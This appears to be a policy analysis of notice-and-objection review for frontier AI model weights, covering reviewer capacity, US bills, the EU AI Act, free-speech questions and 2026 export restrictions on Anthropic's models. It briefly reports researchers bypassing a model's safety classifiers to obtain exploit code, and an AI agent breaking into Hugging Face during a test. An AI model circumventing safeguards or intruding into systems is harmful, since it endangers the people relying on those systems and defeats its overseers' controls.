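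Real notices also arrive in bunches. If 20 came in one month, the five reviewers would have about 92 working days between them, enough to review nine. With a 30-day window, the other eleven could go ahead without a full review, even if the office was idle for the rest of the year. A developer who wanted little scrutiny would therefore have a reason to file in the busiest month.

Hiring a sixth reviewer would raise capacity to 1,320 days and clear the backlog, though busy months would still cause trouble. If a reviewer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a fee of about $2,100 a notice would cover the post. Triage is cheaper. Suppose the five reviewers spend two days screening each notice and another eight days only on those that raise a concern. Screening takes 240 days, which leaves time to fully review 107 notices. The office can keep up if screening clears 13 of the 120, and the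 merger agencies clear a far larger share than that.

The office can also decide in advance which kind of notice will go unread if reviewers run short of time. Suppose 30 of the 120 notices concern readable copies, which nobody can recall, and 90 concern hosted access, which the developer can cut off later. The office could require reviewers to decide on the 30 before any copy is transferred, which takes 300 days, and let the 90 go ahead unless someone objects in time. The remaining 800 days cover 80 of the 90, so all ten unread notices concern hosted access.

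### How long the window should be

A draft of the June 2026 executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to AI models, and a Senate bill proposed 45. The signed order allows up to 30, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That limit is looser than it sounds, because the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

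A 90-day notice period can be longer than the gap between two frontier releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, less than 11 weeks later. With a 90-day window, it would have had to file the notice for Opus 4.6 before releasing Opus 4.5, and probably before finishing Opus 4.6. A 30-day wait would use up a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight models, a 45-day wait more than a third, and a 90-day wait about three quarters. The wait would also delay defenders, who could otherwise use the new model to find and repair flaws.

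However, 30 days may be too short to test a model well. Testers need time to set up the model, learn how it behaves and try hard to draw out any dangerous skills. Officials then have to read the results and perhaps consult other departments. A month is enough for ten reviewer-days of work, but it may not be enough for a serious attempt to find out whether a model can help design a weapon, especially if the experts are busy with another model.

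Filing in two parts and allowing one extension would make a short window workable. The developer could file the recipient, location, custody and withdrawal plan while the model is still in training, and the test results and file hashes once it is finished. The 30 days would start only when the second part arrived, so reviewers could investigate the owners of a foreign data centre during the months of training. The authority could also extend the window once, for stated reasons, in the few cases that need it, so easy cases would not have to wait as long as the hardest. Merger review works this way, taking 30 days for nearly all deals and many months for a few.

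Permission should expire as well. Companies that clear merger review have one year to complete the deal before they must file again. A year is too long for weight transfers because owners, hosts and attack methods change quickly. Ninety days would leave time to complete a transfer without letting a developer stockpile permissions.

### Stopping and shortening the clock

A deadline means little if officials can pause it whenever they like. The NAC rules allow a pause for only three reasons: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event such as extreme weather, and a system failure lasting several days. BIS therefore can't pause the deadline by asking another question. A lapse in funding can still cause a long delay. The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the whole 25-day window.

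BIS has much more freedom with encryption products. It can put a request on hold to get more information, or for any other reason it needs to classify the product accurately, and the days on hold don't count toward the deadline. In merger review, a second request gives the agencies more time, because the new period, usually 30 days, starts only when the companies have substantially complied. Chemical companies can agree to suspend the EPA's review period. These agreements are formally voluntary, but a company that refuses may expect a worse decision, so a review can run longer without the EPA formally missing its deadline.

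For weights, a sensible compromise would be to let the authority stop the clock once, by sending the developer a written list of the missing facts, and restart it when the developer answers. Stopping it because reviewers are busy would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

Incomplete notices raise a similar problem. If the clock starts on the day of filing, a developer can send a vague notice and wait for the review period to run out. If it starts only when the authority calls the notice complete, officials can avoid every deadline by never doing so. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* limits a notice to six items, one ultimate consignee and one end user. BIS returns notices with more parties without acting on them, and a distributor may not be a party at all. These limits are quick to check and stop an exporter from hiding a doubtful customer in a long list. A rule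 for weights could also treat a notice as complete unless officials list gaps within five working days.

Emergencies need a faster route. The FDA can authorise a doctor by telephone to treat a single patient with an unapproved drug, and the doctor then has 15 working days to send the paperwork. The staff investigating the Hugging Face break-in could not sensibly have waited 30 days for a model that would analyse the attack code. An authority could let a developer give named defenders hosted access within hours, with the access ending automatically on a set date and the developer sending a full notice afterwards. It should not use this route for readable copies of the weights, because an end date has no effect on a file that the recipient controls.

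### Small updates and repeat notices

Developers change their models often. If a developer sent monthly updates to 20 recipients and had to file a new notice for each delivery, it would file 240 notices a year, twice the load of the whole office in the example above. Regulators in other fields have had to decide which changes matter.

Under NAC, one notice covers repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the total quantity and value it states. The exporter may base these totals on estimated future sales, but still needs a purchase order for each shipment. Makers of encryption products do not have to file again for a patch or upgrade unless it changes the encryption itself or another feature on which the exception depends. Once a drug trial programme is under way, the sponsor can start a new study without waiting another 30 days, as long as it has sent the FDA the study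 plan and an ethics board has approved the plan.

The quantity limit does not work well for model weights, because a recipient with one readable copy can make many more. The other two ideas are more useful. A developer could send updates to the same recipient at the same site under the original notice and list them in a quarterly report. It would file a new notice for a new recipient or country, a change from hosted access to a copy of the weights, the removal of a safeguard, or a marked increase in a dangerous capability.

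The developer should compare each update with the version in the last full notice, rather than with the previous update. Otherwise it could make a large change through a series of small updates, none of which looks important. For example, ten updates that each raise a score by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total.

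## Deciding on an objection and appealing against it

Once a complete notice arrives, officials must decide whether to allow the transfer, and a developer who is refused needs a way to appeal. No US law sets out such a procedure for weights. The closest existing procedure is in part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations, which governs licence applications for other sensitive goods and technology. Its system for settling disputes between departments dates back to a 1995 executive order.

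### How export officials reach a decision

The exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days to check the application and send it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a legal basis. If a department misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection, but the exporter must still wait for BIS to decide.

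When the departments disagree, the dispute can go through three committees and end with the President.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissatisfied department appeals | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
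| A dissatisfied department appeals | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissatisfied department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

The chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official, hears the other departments and then decides alone. The Advisory Committee of assistant secretaries and the Review Board of cabinet secretaries decide by majority vote. Only a senior official, normally one confirmed by the Senate, can appeal for a department, which discourages disputes over small matters.

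Disagreement can take up 51 of the 90 days, so this procedure would not fit into a 30-day objection window. A shorter version for weights could give reviewers 14 days to object, a dissatisfied department five days to appeal, and the cabinet-level board 11 days to vote, 30 in all. Cabinet secretaries would then have to hear disputes that lower committees now settle.

BIS can also approve an application with conditions. For weights, it might allow hosted access instead of a readable copy, or require the developer to keep the file at a named site. The most useful conditions are those the developer can carry out itself, without relying on the recipient's promises.

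The grounds for refusal are broad. The regulations set a review policy for each type of item and destination, ranging from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. In 2025, BIS planned to apply a presumption of denial to most foreign recipients of weights. The regulations set no formal burden of proof, but in practice the exporter bears it, because the exporter has to supply the facts and BIS can refuse if those facts leave doubt.

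Before BIS denies a licence, it sends the exporter a letter giving notice of the planned denial, its legal basis, the specific reasons as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so courts can hear little except constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers.

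### When an objection is worth its cost

Suppose a transfer has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Delaying it for a 30-day review costs the developer and its customers $60 million. If the review removes the risk entirely, objecting has a net benefit of $40 million. These figures are illustrative, and real reviews won't remove all of the risk.

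If the developer could withdraw access later and so avert 80 per cent of the harm, an objection would prevent only the remaining $20 million. Since the delay would still cost $60 million, objecting would lose $40 million on balance. With these figures, an objection is worthwhile only if later withdrawal would avert less than 40 per cent of the harm. Withdrawing hosted access may well avert more than that, unless the harm happens quickly, but withdrawal would almost certainly avert less if the recipient has a readable copy.

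Officials may also have a cheaper option than delay. Suppose the customer asked for a readable copy but could manage with hosted access, at a cost of $10 million in lost convenience.

| Decision | Cost of the decision | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the readable copy at once | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Hold the readable copy for review | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
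| Allow hosted access only, at once | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |

The result is sensitive to guesses. If the chance of harm is 0.5 per cent, the expected harm falls to $50 million and the delay is no longer worth its cost, even for a readable copy. Nor is it worth its cost if the chance is 1 per cent but the review catches only half the danger. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent one, so the outcome will often depend on who bears the burden of proof and what they must prove. If officials had to prove that harm was likely, they could never stop a 1 per cent risk, however large the harm. A sensible legal standard would therefore consider the size of the possible harm as well as its probability.

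### What the proposals in Congress would do

Members of Congress disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Its comparison table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft bill Anthropic has shared with Congress. None had become law by early December 2026.

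| Proposal | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary, at a hearing within the department |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | No approval for release | The developer, which needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or failure to meet federal standards | The developer on the standards, the Secretary on the danger |
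| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, D.C. | Imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses | Commerce |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary use an emergency procedure to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. There must be a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also create the danger by giving help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,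 or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The bill requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but sets no minimum probability. A 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in harm might qualify, but a developer would argue that it did not.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary serves an order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days, until 10 April at the latest, to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, so the Secretary might have only five days to replace it with a final order. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding on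 the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" and give the developer all the information behind the order. That is better for the developer than a BIS denial letter, which can leave out secret reasons. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it. The developer may then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it, though the court must set a schedule within ten days.

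An order could restrict only certain users, purposes or forms of access, so the Secretary could stop the transfer of readable copies and leave hosted access open. It would normally cover fine-tuned and compressed versions too, as well as later models trained largely on the original's answers. It would therefore cover many of the distilled models that a rule based on computing would miss. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of it and acted together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

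Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The maximum is five times the daily cost of delay in the example above, which should be enough to make a company obey. The July bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent officials from repeating the June 2026 letter to Anthropic on those grounds, but they might still try to use export law for a different national-security reason.

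Critics mostly say the July bill does too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that it leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. This is fair, since the Secretary can step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security without the Senate confirmation that other Commerce under secretaries need. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also override state laws. The appointment matters less for emergency orders, because the Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

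Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, has since revised the proposal so that stronger state laws stay in force. The other, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a regulator with doubts could withhold approval. Licensing suits the publication of weights much better than hosted access. It could also face backlogs like those that delayed reviews of new chemicals.

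The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power would not be limited to imminent catastrophe, and a 1 per cent risk of enormous harm could plausibly be enough to block a release. Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, alongside the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a separate proposal of the same name from Senator Mark Warner, for a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

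The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down models already in service (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

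The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if a company offers them to others, earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing, so it might escape unless regulators treated it as a new version of an older system. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, in an incident that began during an internal test. Read strictly, the duty to keep a working off switch could also rule out publishing the weights of a covered model, because nobody can switch off downloaded copies.

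Anthropic's draft gives the government the least power to act alone. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The threshold is similar to FRONTIER's, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, because it lost two models to a Commerce letter in June. The US government does have to go to court to block a merger, though, and that system works reasonably well. Officials have time to prepare a case during the 30-day merger wait, whereas if a developer could publish weights without waiting, Commerce might reach the judge too late.

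The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a notice-and-objection process. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would assign testing to an agency that knows a great deal about cyberattacks but is also a spy agency with its own uses for the flaws that such models find.

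According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working in September on another bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power to give the government.

Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. President Trump has bristled at anything that could slow the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's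 worst harms*, 2026), so a law will probably need many Republican votes. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, lets the European Commission step in after developers notify it about powerful general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

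The developer must give notice but does not need permission to release the model, and there is no set period for objections. It must still meet its other duties, such as testing for serious risks, reducing them and protecting the weights. If the Commission has concerns, it can demand documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to fix breaches, reduce risks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

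Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require measures that reduce risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawing a model is far more drastic, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would need strong reasons in practice. The developer has a right to be heard before the decision and can challenge it in the EU's General Court within two months, but the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it. Under Article 101, the developer can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring the measure.

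Developers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, but its enforcement powers started only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had only four months to gather documents, test a model, hold a dialogue and order a withdrawal, so nobody yet knows how well withdrawal, its strongest measure, works. It should work on a hosted model. If the weights have been published, the Commission could make the developer take down its own download page, but could not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded.

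### Whether weights are speech

A US developer refused permission to publish weights could argue that the refusal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publishing, known as prior restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

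The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film. The censor can hold up the film only for a short, fixed period before a court reviews the decision, the court must rule quickly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove its case. In 1971 the Court applied similar limits to customs officers who seized obscene photographs, giving the government 14 days to start a case and the courts another 60 to decide it.

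The strongest precedent for treating weights as speech comes from export law. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for him, holding that the code was expressive and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and too little court oversight. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

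The main reply is that weights function as tools. People load a model's 2.8 trillion numbers into a computer to make it do something, rather than reading them for ideas as programmers read source code. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports this reply. The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did. A rule based on a model's ability to break into computers could be defended in the same way.

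The reply is strong when a company sells a copy of its weights to a bank, since this is hard to tell apart from selling a machine. It is weaker when researchers publish weights so that others can study how the model works, because the file is part of what they want to communicate. Courts might therefore protect publication more than private transfers, even though officials' mistakes about publication would be the most serious.

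Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* argues that language models' output is speech and that nearly all regulation of the models is therefore unconstitutional. One reader replied that at most the output is speech, while most regulation targets conduct such as testing and data handling. The reader's reply is more convincing. Even if the original argument were right, it would apply more to hosted access than to weights, because a weights file is not output.

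If a court treated weights as speech, the existing export procedure would be the hardest to defend, because it leaves the courts so little to review. FRONTIER would be easier to defend, since its provisional orders last no more than 45 days and a judge can review its final orders, but the developer has to bring the case and the judge defers to the Secretary. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best because the government must go to court and persuade a judge. The government could argue that its rules concern what a model can do and not any message. In that case, a 2002 ruling on permits for events in Chicago's parks suggests that clear standards and access to a court would be enough.

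Congress could require developers to give notice and wait 14 days before releasing readable weights. The government could extend the wait only by suing within those 14 days, and would have to prove the danger to a judge. If the judge took the full 60 days that the Supreme Court allowed in the customs case, the developer could lose 74 days, about three-fifths of a four-month lead over open-weight rivals. Congress could reduce that loss by setting a shorter limit for the court's decision.

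## How the United States reviewed and restricted models in 2026

The United States had no law requiring notice in 2026, so officials who worried about particular models used an executive order inviting voluntary cooperation, private letters under export law, and requests to developers. For several weeks in June and July, they used these to control who could use the strongest new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

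### Project Glasswing and the June order

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos. Its restricted release to defenders, called Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with a few dozen organisations, and by June about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026). Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog that cites the news site The Hacker News, says the project has found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, of which 1,094 have been confirmed so far.

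President Trump took up the idea of trusted partners on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. The NSA's director would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". Because the test measures only hacking, a model that is very good at helping to design a biological weapon could fall outside the review.

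The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and choose trusted partners jointly with officials. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before its public release. A developer who followed the order could therefore wait much longer than 30 days to release its model to the public.

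The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing limits only what the section on frontier models authorises. It does not stop an agency from using another law, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its standards institute. Ten days later, Commerce used its own powers under export law.

### The letter of 12 June

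Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic tested them with the US government before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved Fable's release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

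Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

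This is-informed letter required a licence, "until further notice", for any foreign national's access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the letter. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

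Commerce usually sends such letters to stop sales to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used its 2018 power over emerging technologies, one of the letter's two legal grounds.

Press accounts disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic made a similar complaint, saying officials had given it only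 verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

### How strong the security case was

The government had good reason to worry about the models in general. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present and that someone would probably find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. If a foreign spy agency found one first, it could get much of Mythos 5's skill through an ordinary customer account.

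The administration also said that Anthropic failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An official who believed this and could not quickly judge how serious the bypass was had an argument for stopping access first and investigating afterwards. Anthropic hosted both models, so it could turn them back on if the concerns proved unfounded.

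The evidence about this particular bypass is much weaker. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A foreign spy agency could therefore have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

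The letter also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although Amazon's report concerned Fable 5. Only a limited group that Anthropic had already vetted could use Mythos 5, and losing it left those organisations with a weaker tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Commerce could reply that a model with fewer safeguards would do more harm in the wrong hands, but it could have restricted Fable 5 alone while it checked the partner list.

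### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the restriction. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

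Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees, without a licence. Anthropic could apply this list because it no longer had to establish each user's nationality. It described the approved group as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so foreign Glasswing partners had to keep waiting. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the restriction on Fable 5 stayed. Mayer Brown says this letter came one week after the first, but the dates are two weeks apart.

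On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter telling Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence is "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for government testing. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, testers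 at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The exact terms of the commitments have not been made public. Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or "should circumstances change", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, so the government kept some influence over the partner list.

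Some websites give a different date for Fable 5's return. Corsummit (2026), for example, wrongly describes a six-day shutdown that ended on 18 June with new nationality checks. The four House members wrote that same day about the model's "continued unavailability", and Lutnick's letter of 26 June left it restricted. Anthropic's announcement of 30 June mentions no nationality checks.

### OpenAI's limited launch

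OpenAI received no public order, but it also had to change its plans. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI had shown officials the model's abilities beforehand. It said it limited the launch at their request and had told the government about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

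It is unclear how much say officials had over individual customers. OpenAI's wording suggests that it drew up the list and showed it to officials, while PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration approved the partners. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI needed officials' agreement for the wider launch and was unlikely to keep a customer they objected to.

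That agreement came on 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The limited preview had lasted 12 days, and general release followed that month. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for future models, and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

Twelve days of limited access to a hosted model is a small burden if officials learn something from it. But the June order contains no rule for such a request, and outsiders don't know what officials were checking or what OpenAI had to show them before they agreed.

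### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion, the legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the first letter in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product around Fable 5. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that AI moves so fast that the company could never make up for what it lost while the model was unavailable.

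Legion asked the court to restore its access while the case continued (Mealey's, *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored*, 2026). It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and a separate emergency-powers law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). This was a sensible choice, because courts can hear few other arguments against an export decision.

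The court never decided that question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion dropped the case after Fable 5 returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on 31 July. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal leaves Commerce free to send a similar letter and the next company free to make the same argument. It also shows a practical weakness in relying on courts, since officials can end a restriction before a judge rules on it but after the company has suffered most of the harm.

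### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, roughly on the order's deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published the text as of 10 September, CBS News reported. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

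The voluntary arrangement with developers excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that such an arrangement "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). That is true, since the US government cannot expect a laboratory in Beijing to volunteer, but the exclusion also covers American developers who publish their weights.

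Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. By September, relations had improved. Asked whether he trusted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick said that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). He may only have meant that Anthropic had fixed its safeguards. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a company regained access by making its model safer or by pleasing the administration.

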